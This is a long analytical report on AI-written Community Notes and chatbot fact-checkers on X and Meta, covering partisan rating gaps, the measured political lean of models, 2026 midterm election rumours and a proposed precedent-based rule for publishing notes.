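Raters saw the AI notes as better sourced and more neutral than human notes, but critics called both kinds incorrect about equally often. The AI notes' higher ratings therefore seem to reflect their sources and tone more than their accuracy, which nobody checked independently.

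The AI writer's main weakness was writing notes that were rated "Note not needed". It often mistook jokes, satire or personal opinions for factual claims, even though it was prompted to research how other users had understood the post.

The published figures combine the reasons given by left-leaning and right-leaning raters, so they don't show whether the two sides object to AI notes for different reasons. Right-leaning critics might mainly call the notes biased, for example, while left-leaning critics mainly call them unnecessary. Researchers could separate the reasons by rater factor using X's public data.

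### Why the AI notes gained less on the right

The choice of sources is a plausible cause. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, the BBC in 4.2%, Snopes in 3.9% and CNN in 2.4%. Human contributors cited each of these in less than 2% of their notes, but cited posts on X in 18.7%, compared with 4.2% for the AI. Although the research prompt specified outlets from across the political spectrum, the AI's ten most cited websites included no conservative news outlet. Its notes averaged only 1.5 links, so even if the AI collected politically varied evidence, a note could still cite just one mainstream source.

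These sources were good by the usual standards. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, gave the AI's sources an average of 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting and the human contributors' sources 3.2, although it covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the humans'. But these sources may not persuade raters on the distrustful side of the second divide that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

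Earlier studies do not settle whether sources explain the gap. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports 41% higher odds of a helpful rating for notes that linked to professional fact-checkers. *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) finds that, compared with rejected notes, helpful notes had more left-wing and more right-wing sources relative to centrist ones. Neither result shows how left-leaning and right-leaning raters responded to the same source.

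Li and Bakker added length, tone, readability and number of links to their regression, and the difference between left-leaning and right-leaning raters hardly changed. This doesn't rule out the sources as a cause, because the model assumes that an extra link changes everyone's predicted rating by the same amount, so it could not explain why the two sides react differently. Their test of individual websites made the same assumption. A better test would let the effect of a Reuters or CNN link vary with the rater's politics.

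Another possible explanation is that the AI writer corrected more posts by right-leaning authors. The researchers compared the posts' topics but not their authors' parties. On the 814 posts that had both AI and human notes, the AI's lead was about 9 points among left-leaning raters and 5 among right-leaning raters. The gap between the two groups narrowed from about 6 points to 4, so differences in which posts received notes can explain only part of it.

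Human and AI notes on the same post may still have taken opposite positions, because only human contributors can submit notes that defend a post, and neither of the two filters that Li and Bakker describe would have removed such notes. If many of the flagged posts came from the right, these defences would have raised the average rating of human notes among right-leaning raters and lowered it among left-leaning ones. That could produce the observed pattern even if the AI's corrections were no more slanted than human corrections. Removing the defences from the data would test this.

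The AI writer's decisions to skip posts could also have favoured one side. GPT-5-mini was instructed to write nothing when in doubt. Of the posts it classified as not needing a note, 38.6% later received one from a human, and 7.8% received one that gained helpful status. Without data on the post authors' parties, we can't tell whether the AI writer missed more misleading posts from one side than the other.

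The AI label seems a less likely cause of the gap. Miller and colleagues explain that the rating form identifies AI notes in purple text, and some contributors object to them. In Collaborative Notes, De and colleagues found that 4.8% of suggestions opposed using AI at all. But the label could explain the gap only if right-leaning raters disliked it more. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found that Republicans were more inclined to trust AI search results.

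There is also evidence that such labels have little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages that were labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or not labelled. In the first group, 94.6% believed the label, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. Contributors on X may react differently, since they are judging whether a note should be displayed and are probably more politically committed than most survey participants.

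Finally, the text of the AI notes may have leaned left. Raters called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes, which suggests that tone was not the problem. But a note can use neutral language and still omit a fact that would help one side. Models may also have political leanings, discussed in the next section. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that correct fact-checks from such models worked for both liberals and conservatives. That is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment measured whether people's trust in headlines became more accurate, and people can learn from a fact-check they consider unfair.

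Sources and human notes defending posts seem the most promising explanations, because each could plausibly affect the two sides differently and no one has properly tested either. Several causes may also have acted together.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could begin with equally misleading posts from Republicans and Democrats, and obtain one human correction and one AI correction for each. They would then show each rater a randomly chosen version of a note, varying its source and label independently of its text. The sources would have to support the same fact, for example a Reuters report and a conservative newspaper's report of the same court ruling. The possible causes predict different results:

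| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sources | The left–right gap shrinks when the same text cites an outlet that the right trusts |
| Choice of posts, or human defences of posts | The gap disappears when humans and the AI correct the same balanced set of posts |
| AI label | The gap disappears when the label is hidden, and appears when human notes carry it |
| Slanted text | The gap remains with the same posts, equivalent sources and no label |

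In the field test, the AI advantage was 0.095 among left-leaning raters and 0.012 among right-leaning raters, a gap of 0.083. If the label accounts for the whole gap and ratings vary as much as they did in that test, about 3,000 ratings, split evenly between left and right, would give an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 12,000 ratings. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because ratings from the same person or of the same note are not fully independent.

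Only X could run the full experiment on its platform, because it controls the AI label. Other researchers could recruit active contributors for a survey that copies X's rating form. They would need both moderates and people from the far right of the rater scale, because the field test suggests that the AI advantage disappears somewhere between those two groups.

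## Chatbots that check facts without a crowd vote

X displays an AI-written note only after contributors with different viewpoints approve it, but a chatbot's answer appears without a vote. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in a reply to any post and ask whether the post is true. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account. Skipping the vote removes partisan rating, but also the step that stops a one-sided correction from appearing. Users still decide which posts to ask about, and they can now choose which chatbot checks them.

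### Who asks, and about whose posts

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. The revised version covers 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). The results by party below come from an earlier version, which had slightly more requests.

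Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand's summary of the results. Both bots work on X, so the political mix of its users can't explain why requesters lean Republican for one bot and Democratic for the other. People seem to prefer a checker they associate with their own side.

Users from both parties asked chatbots more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts questioned. In the Birdwatch pilot, by contrast, users mostly challenged posts from the other party.

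This finding is compatible with partisan selection. Suppose a neutral user would question two Republican posts for every Democratic one, perhaps because Republican posts reach more people or contain more doubtful claims. If partisanship multiplies that ratio by 1.5 for Democrats and divides it by 1.5 for Republicans, Democrats will question three Republican posts for every Democratic one, and Republicans will question about 1.3. Both groups question more Republican posts, but each is harder on its opponents than a neutral user would be. The finding rules out only a partisan preference strong enough to outweigh whatever draws both groups to Republican posts.

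Asking a chatbot about a post is also less of an accusation than writing a note on it. Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts in the sample and called 51.4% of them true. Some users presumably had real doubts, but others may have wanted a favourable verdict on an ally's post to use against opponents in the thread. Wack and Warren classified the questions with a language model, which labelled about a quarter of them rhetorical or not really questions.

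As with notes, better answers can't make up for an uneven choice of posts. To fix that, developers would have to check posts that nobody had asked about or change who asks. X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times, which changes who can ask.

### Quick answers that few people see

The harm from uneven selection depends on how many people read the answers. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Grok typically answered in under three minutes, but the median answer was displayed only 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. About 18% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something, and another 37% asked for information.

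Contributors write notes on few of the posts that users ask Grok about. Of the 69,157 posts in the study, 4.9% had a note of any kind. Among posts users asked Grok to verify, 10.0% had a note and 2.2% had one with helpful status. Wack and Warren found somewhat more overlap in early 2026, with notes on 15.6% of posts and displayed notes on 3.3%. They looked only at requests for verification and left out replies, which rarely receive notes.

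When both systems addressed a post, Grok was usually faster. In 85.7% of cases where a post eventually received a helpful note, someone had asked Grok about it before the note became visible. Chatbots can also answer on subjects where posts are less likely to receive a helpful note. In Bobek and colleagues' data, political posts had about 29% lower odds of receiving one than other posts with similar features, while 38% of the Grok exchanges touched on politics.

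A chatbot can also tell users that a post is accurate, whereas X never shows the public a note that defends a post. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied. A chatbot can therefore favour a party by wrongly calling its opponents' posts inaccurate or its supporters' posts accurate.

For now, an unfair answer from Grok misleads far fewer people than an unfair note under a popular post. That would change if chatbots replaced the notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used Community Notes activity in the three months before Grok's launch to project activity in the next three. Note requests, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below that projection. The timing suggests that some people asked Grok instead of writing or rating notes, but three months is a short period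 to forecast from, and other changes on X could have had the same effect. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were no less likely to receive a helpful note, though this doesn't test whether Grok drew contributors away from the programme as a whole.

### How often the answers are right

Both bots rated posts by Republicans inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. Left-leaning requesters are unlikely to explain this for Grok, whose requesters were disproportionately Republican. The result agrees with the evidence from notes and from links to low-quality news sites, but it isn't fully independent of that evidence, because the chatbots may rely on the same sources as the human checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, observes that Grok still draws on Wikipedia and Reuters, even though its owner, Elon Musk, has disparaged both.

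To test accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok-3, the version in use for much of the period, agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%). With only 188 posts, Grok's true rate could be several points higher or lower. The earlier version of the paper used only 100 posts and found a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the professionals. Some later papers still cite that result.

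The professionals agreed so little that this standard is easy to meet, and their disagreement shows that many of the posts were open to interpretation. An overall agreement rate also does not show whether the errors favour one party.

The choice of chatbot can change the verdict. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings, one true and one false, 13.6% of the time. Newer models may disagree less. Wack and Warren gave a sample of posts from 2026 to a Perplexity model, and among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

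### What tests of political leaning measure

Most studies find that language models lean left politically, with Grok as a partial exception. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play roles in 20 political scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this slight right lean could be chance. In a smaller test, reported in PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*, Grok responded to ten polarising statements much as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini did.

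Measurements of a language model's political leaning depend heavily on the method. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that models describe themselves as centrist, but their answers to individual propositions place them on the libertarian left. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 issues, using five prompting methods. All nine leaned the same way on only eight issues, and switching the language of the prompt was the most effective way to change a model's stance.

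Forcing a model to choose can make its partisan lean look stronger than it is. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that its developer interface, which the researchers used, does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

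These percentages show how consistently each model picked a party, so even a model that rated one party's candidate only slightly higher in every race would choose that party 100% of the time. Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). For fact-checking, what a chatbot finds when it searches may therefore matter as much as any partisan leaning it acquired in training.

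How well models judge facts also depends heavily on the evidence they have. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models did poorly unless the researchers gave them selected evidence. On X, readers often can't tell what evidence Grok used. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, whereas an AI-written note must include one.

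Some of the measured left lean may come from accuracy. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that training a model to be honest and harmless necessarily pushes it to the left. An honest model will reject claims such as climate change denial, which are more common on the far right, and a harmless one will avoid exclusionary or demeaning content, a priority that liberals tend to share.

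The argument about honesty is sound if bias means treating equally misleading claims differently. The argument about harmlessness is weaker, because developers choose which harms count. Hagendorff notes that developers have not trained models to respect authority or tradition, which suggests that the lean results partly from their choices and is not inevitable.

None of these tests measures whether a model is equally strict with equally misleading claims from each party, which is what matters most for fact-checking. A model could favour higher taxes in every questionnaire and still judge statistics about taxes fairly. It could also score as perfectly centrist but treat one party's exaggerations as lies and the other's as simplifications.

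### Summaries that soften one party's praise more than its criticism

A chatbot that checks a claim has to summarise what it finds, and it can introduce a slant in doing so without stating anything false. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, measured this with 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. The AI tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser each summarised every article, producing 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2 then labelled the stance of each article and summary towards each party as positive, neutral or negative.

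The summaries were generally less partisan than the articles, and more than 95% of neutral articles stayed neutral. But the tools did not treat the two parties alike:

| Stance of the article | Number of articles | Share given a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

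The summaries softened praise and criticism of Democrats at about the same rate, but softened praise of Republicans at almost twice the rate of criticism. About five articles criticised Republicans for every one that favoured them. After the softening in the table, that ratio rose to about 6.6 among the summaries. For Democrats, it barely changed, from 2.8 to 2.9. These ratios leave out the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side. Readers of the summaries would see less partisan coverage of both parties, but what remained would tilt further against Republicans.

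All three browsers showed this pattern. Edge gave more neutral summaries to 53% of articles favourable to Republicans and 24% of those critical of them, while Comet did so for 31% and 20%. Factual errors explained little of the gap, since the summaries were about equally accurate for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences.

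Xia and colleagues caution that the difference may come from how the articles express their stances. For example, the articles may praise with adjectives, which any summary would drop, but criticize by reporting events, such as a court ruling, that a good summary has to include.

The labelling could also exaggerate the gap. In a check of 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with human labels of stances towards Republicans 82% of the time. If it mislabelled 1% of the neutral articles as favourable to Republicans and another 1% as critical, the errors would make up about a tenth of the favourable group, because favourable articles are rare, but only about 2% of the critical group. The summaries of the mislabelled articles would mostly look neutral, so the tools would seem to have softened those articles. Errors of this size would explain about five of the 19 percentage points between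 the two Republican groups, so the gap is probably real but smaller than it appears.

### Fact-checking bots built to lean left or right

The audit measured what AI tools wrote but not how it affected readers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested the effect on readers with two fact-checking bots built on the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles. The other was set up the same way with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite professional fact-checkers where possible.

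In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. They then questioned one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the rest, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one bot after seeing examples of the outlets each used. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. Liberals were more partisan in their choice than conservatives, the reverse of the pattern on X, where Republicans preferred Grok more strongly than Democrats preferred Perplexity.

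Both bots were mostly accurate. Depending on the experiment, the left bot correctly labelled 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones, while the right bot correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. A conservative who chose the right bot therefore got slightly worse information, mainly because that bot more often failed to confirm true headlines.

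People moved towards the bot's verdict whether or not it was correct:

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both bots assigned | Change in trust, bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct confirmation. No group rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. However, trust moved in opposite directions depending on the verdict, which suggests that the verdicts caused most of the change.

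The bot's politics mattered little. When a true headline was far from a participant's politics, a correct confirmation raised trust less if the participant also saw the bot as politically distant. For false headlines, the distance between participant and bot made no clear difference. This is encouraging, but both bots had to cite professional fact-checkers, which probably kept them more accurate than a truly partisan bot would be. The accuracy figures also combine headlines that favour each party, so they would not show whether either bot made more mistakes against one side.

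### When the chatbot has a political reputation

The bots in those experiments were new to everyone who used them, whereas some people already know Grok. Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that the checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines. Naming Perplexity did not have this effect.

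A reputation for bias can weaken a correction even when the text stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them truthfully. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read a strongly worded message that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The share who abandoned the misconception altogether was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it.

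People who read the warning wrote longer messages to the chatbot and argued with it more. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The warning did not dispute any of the specific claims ChatGPT later made, so a politician could make supporters resist accurate corrections without showing that any of them were wrong.

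## Election rumours in 2026 and accurate notes that were never shown

The 2026 midterms were the first US national elections in which AI note writers worked alongside human contributors. Even so, 93.1% of the election falsehoods that NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sites, found on X before the vote carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard found notes on only 13 posts, which implies a sample of about 188. Elon Musk had made at least four false claims about the elections, and none of them had a note.

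NewsGuard picked the posts, so 93.1% is not an estimate for all election falsehoods on X. The figure also doesn't explain why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote a note, the writer couldn't find the evidence in time, or raters didn't approve it. Better AI note writers could help with the first two problems but may not help much with the third.

### The candidate with zero of 24,000 votes

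Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, examined a case in which contributors wrote plenty of notes. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate, had received none of them. One post got 4.6 million views.

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the claim to a lag in the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed first added new votes for a group of candidates that included Nithya Raman and the incumbent, Karen Bass, then added votes for Pratt's group sixty seconds later. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, before Pratt's new votes appeared. Across both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). Poynter,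 a journalism institute, also attributed the claim to the lag in a fact-check published on 11 June. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

Twenty-nine posts making the claim had about 25 million views in total by 10 June, and contributors had proposed 60 notes on them. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, and AI writers wrote 13 of the notes. None of the notes gained helpful status.

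NoteTracker, a dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University, classified nearly all of the notes as deadlocked rather than as having too few ratings. DiResta concludes that when one party's supporters are committed to a false claim, their disagreement can amount to a veto on correcting it.

That is probably what happened, but DiResta's figures do not split the ratings by side. In the simplified version of X's formula, a note that 95% of left-leaning raters approve needs approval from only 25% of right-leaning raters to reach 0.40. If the left approved the notes that strongly, more than three-quarters of right-leaning raters must not have approved them. X's public ratings would show whether this happened. Many of the 60 notes also made the same point and were probably rated by overlapping groups of people, so they are not 60 separate tests.

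The choice of sources may have made agreement harder. DiResta lists the county's results page, a feed from the election-results company Decision Desk HQ, and a project that charted the county's data. Someone who believes the county rigged the count has little reason to trust the county's figures. Essayli's statement might have persuaded more Republicans, but it is not among the sources she lists. The case therefore shows that well-sourced corrections can fail, but not that every correction would have.

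### When a bot cannot get the evidence

In October, DiResta described an AI note writer she had built for the midterms. It monitors note requests about US elections and uses several models to choose posts, draft notes and check each other's output. She approves each note before it goes to raters.

Finding evidence was harder than DiResta expected. State and local government websites and social media platforms often block automated visitors, so the bot may not be able to read an election official's answer to a rumour on Facebook, even though a person can. X charges for automated access to its posts, so DiResta would have to pay for the bot to retrieve an official's reply there. If the bot can't access a reply, it can't use the information until a reporter or fact-checker publishes it somewhere the bot can read.

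Evidence about very recent events may not exist yet. A video of a ballot worker doing something odd could show fraud or a routine procedure, and someone with local knowledge has to find out which. On Election Day, the officials who could explain it are busy running the election.

X's AI, Grok, had this problem in Los Angeles. While drafting a Collaborative Note, which contributors help revise, it checked whether the screenshot was real instead of whether the claim was true. Early versions incorrectly stated that Pratt had received no additional votes in that batch. Later versions were accurate, and the mistaken ones never gained helpful status.

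Election offices could solve part of the problem by letting bots read their websites and by answering rumours quickly. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA posted quick answers in 2020 on a page called Rumor Control. Until election offices do both, bots will depend on journalists and professional fact-checkers. Some raters distrust these sources, so poor access to official evidence can also make it harder for raters to agree.

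Evidence was easier to find for a rumour about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. Goldin and Bedayn (2026), in *Posts falsely claim Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico was at a mental facility*, report that after he had made no public appearance for nine days, Republican officials and conservative social media users claimed he had suffered a mental health crisis. Talarico said he had the flu. Gore (2026), in *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor*, reports that an Ohio mental health centre denied he had been a patient there. DiResta's bot submitted a note correcting the claim. She discusses this as part of the problem of getting people to agree on facts, not of finding them.

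### Missing notes and undisplayed notes

DiResta started from notes that people had written, so every post in her Los Angeles data had at least one. To learn how often false posts get no note at all, researchers have to start from the posts. de la Fuente and colleagues, at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), did this for two events in 2024. They took 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and 50 with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July. Their percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

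| | Hurricane posts | Trump shooting posts |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed note | 10% | 20% |
| Proposed notes, none displayed | 45% | 12% |
| No note proposed | 45% | 68% |

Contributors proposed notes on more than half of the hurricane posts, but fewer than one in five of the posts with proposed notes had one displayed. They proposed notes on about a third of the shooting posts, and over 60% of those posts had a note displayed. More or faster writers would therefore have helped most with the shooting posts, while the hurricane posts also needed more support from raters. The samples are small, and some notes went undisplayed because they received too few ratings.

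The ISD researchers reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 election that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had displayed only two. The misleading posts without a displayed note included false claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. Notes with the most votes tend to be the most disputed, so X may display a larger share of accurate election notes in general.

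Counting displayed notes by topic can hide this gap. ISD found that most displayed notes about conspiracy theories covered subjects such as the moon landing, the flat Earth and weather manipulation. Claims about stolen elections were more widespread and more politically important, but less likely to receive a note.

### Meta's notes before the midterms

Meta's programme ran during a nationwide US election for the first time in 2026. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as concerning US politics. Mantzarlis agreed with the model on 90% of the notes he checked.

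ISD had classified 22% of the notes displayed on X as "politics and conflict". The periods and categories differ, but Meta's contributors do not seem to have avoided politics. Some of their notes debunked claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag.

However, many of the notes offered unnecessary context or opinions instead of fact-checks. Similarly, Poynter (2024) found that a third of the notes rated helpful in its sample from X on Election Day 2024 were on posts with nothing to fact-check. Requiring agreement does not prevent this, since people on both sides can approve a note that adds little.

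Nobody outside Meta can tell whether its raters also blocked accurate election notes, because Meta publishes only the notes it displays. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a figure from Meta that the company displayed 6% of proposed notes. If that rate held during the campaign, outside researchers could not see the other 94%.

### Whether each side should have a veto

Keith Coleman, who leads the Community Notes programme at X, argues that its strict rule for showing notes maintains trust in them among people with different perspectives (Ortutay, 2024, *X’s crowd-sourced ‘Community Notes’ fact checks*). R Street adds that under a majority vote, partisan blocs could promote or suppress notes.

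The Los Angeles notes offer some support for this view. In eight of the 60, the writer argued that the false claim was true, and one put the odds of Pratt's result at "1 in trillions". The rule that blocked 51 accurate notes also blocked these eight. Under a majority vote, some of the eight could have appeared if most of the people who saw the posts and rated the notes already believed the rumour.

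Columbia Journalism Review describes other errors that raters stopped, including an AI note that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Trump's presidency. People in both parties knew Trump was president then, so a majority vote would probably have rejected that note too.

However, people who benefit from a false post can organise to keep it uncorrected. Besides the Kennedy case, Columbia Journalism Review found at least twenty instances in which two Telegram channels urged subscribers to rate notes on their posts unhelpful. ISD found that Jackson Hinkle, one of the users whose posts attract the most notes, made 24 such appeals in 2024. Half of those posts no longer have a visible note, though it is hard to prove that the appeals caused this.

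A lower threshold would not settle the dispute, because X cannot use ratings alone to distinguish an accurate note that the right rejects from a false note that the left rejects. If X lowered the required score from 0.40 to 0.30, an accurate note with 95% approval on the left and 5% on the right would now pass under the simplified formula, but so would a false note with those percentages reversed.

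To display one and not the other, X would need information from outside the ratings, such as a professional fact-checker's verdict. But people who distrust fact-checkers might then distrust the notes as well. ISD's researchers suspect that people trust the programme partly because notes seldom appear on controversial posts. DiResta sees notes as a complement to professional fact-checking. The Straits Times reports that Meta's Oversight Board has said notes are not an adequate replacement for it.

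A veto that both parties can use equally may still help one more than the other. If most false claims about an election come from one side, blocking 90% of corrections to each side's claims leaves more of that side's false claims uncorrected. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of *The Atlantic*, who called X the place where Trump supporters look for examples of voter fraud. Both of DiResta's cases were rumours that spread on the right, so they do not show whether left-leaning raters would block corrections to their own side's rumours as firmly.

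### Publishing by precedent

Some notes stay hidden even though raters on both sides like them, because too few people rate them. Laprevotte's proposal, published in November 2026, is aimed at these notes. X's formula behaves as though every note starts with about nine extra ratings that give it no credit. The fewer real ratings a note has, the better they have to be:

required average support = 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 ÷ number of ratings)

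Support here means how far the ratings exceed what the model predicts from the raters' leniency and viewpoints. A note with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76, while one with 50 needs 0.47. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met the main formula's other conditions, and found that 33.7% would pass with enough further ratings like the ones they had. But of those at least 180 days old, 44.3% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

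The proposed rule compares a note's ratings with those of notes X has already published. It sorts raters into two sides by the sign of their rater factor. For each side, it adds up the support, the opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. This gives eight totals. X would publish a note if it met four conditions:

- It does at least as well on all eight totals as each of at least five notes that X published earlier.
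- No note that X rejected does at least as well as it on all eight.
- Its total support is equivalent to at least about eight typical ratings.
- It would still meet these conditions after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

Suppose the weakest published notes all had a support total of 4 on the left and 2 on the right. A new note with 5 on the left and 3 on the right could pass if its other totals were good enough. A note with 40 on the left and 1 on the right would fail, because extra support on one side cannot make up for a shortage on the other. In that respect the rule is stricter than X's formula, which lets extra support on one side partly make up for the shortage.

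Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. To compare quality, he used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, which avoids the problem of partisans choosing what to rate:

| Published by | Notes | Helpful share of random raters' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

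Adding the new notes to those X already displays would increase the total by 39%, and there is little sign that the new notes are worse than those only X chose. When both systems published a note, the precedent rule published it a median of 0.9 hours earlier. These results measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, and they combine the verdicts of left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

About a third of the notes that the rule added early would have failed it on the ratings they had when their status became final. Waiting until then to apply the rule would still add 22,351 notes, with a helpful share of 91.0%, but would lose the advantage of adding them early.

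The rule would also make it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier for them to get bad ones published. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's present system. Five accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

It probably would not have led to the Los Angeles notes being shown. Among the notes it added, the median share of "not helpful" ratings was 6.4%, compared with 15.0% for the notes that only X published. It also counts opposition as a running total, which must stay as low for a candidate note as it did for the note's precedents. A widely rated election note with determined opponents would soon exceed that limit, however many supporters it had.

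### What precedents could carry forward

The precedent rule uses only ratings, not the text of notes, so a published note about a cryptocurrency scam can serve as a precedent for one about vote counting. Unlike a model trained on the notes' text, the rule therefore cannot learn that X has displayed more corrections of Republican posts, or associate one party's vocabulary with falsehood.

Past partisanship could still affect which notes are published, through the ratings. If X had published thousands of notes with strong support on the left and modest support on the right, but only three with the reverse pattern, a new note of the first kind would easily have five precedents, while one of the second kind would not. Only an extreme imbalance would have this effect, because the rule requires five precedents rather than a proportional share. Rejections are more of a concern, since a single rejected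 note with better ratings is enough to block a new one.

The rule also adjusts each rating for the rater's past leniency. Suppose a right-leaning rater has approved only 20% of notes, mostly because the rest corrected Republicans. Ignoring the caps on individual ratings, another rejection from this rater adds 0.2 to the opposition, while an approval adds 0.8 to the support. For someone who approves 80% of notes, the numbers are reversed. Rejections from people who reject most notes therefore count for less, which could help accurate corrections of the rater's own side. But the rule would also discount rejections from a fair-minded rater who had seen many bad notes.

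Laprevotte suggests that a later version could give more weight to precedents on similar subjects. This would make inheritance more likely. Election notes have succeeded far less often than notes about scams, and those that did succeed had to be acceptable to both sides at the time. A new election note would then have fewer relevant precedents, and these would disproportionately concern the least disputed claims.

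Researchers could test the existing proposal for partisan bias by swapping the left and right totals of every new note while leaving the precedents unchanged. A rule that treats the parties alike should publish the original and swapped versions equally often. If notes disliked by the right were published more often than otherwise identical notes disliked by the left, or the reverse, the difference would have to come from the precedents.
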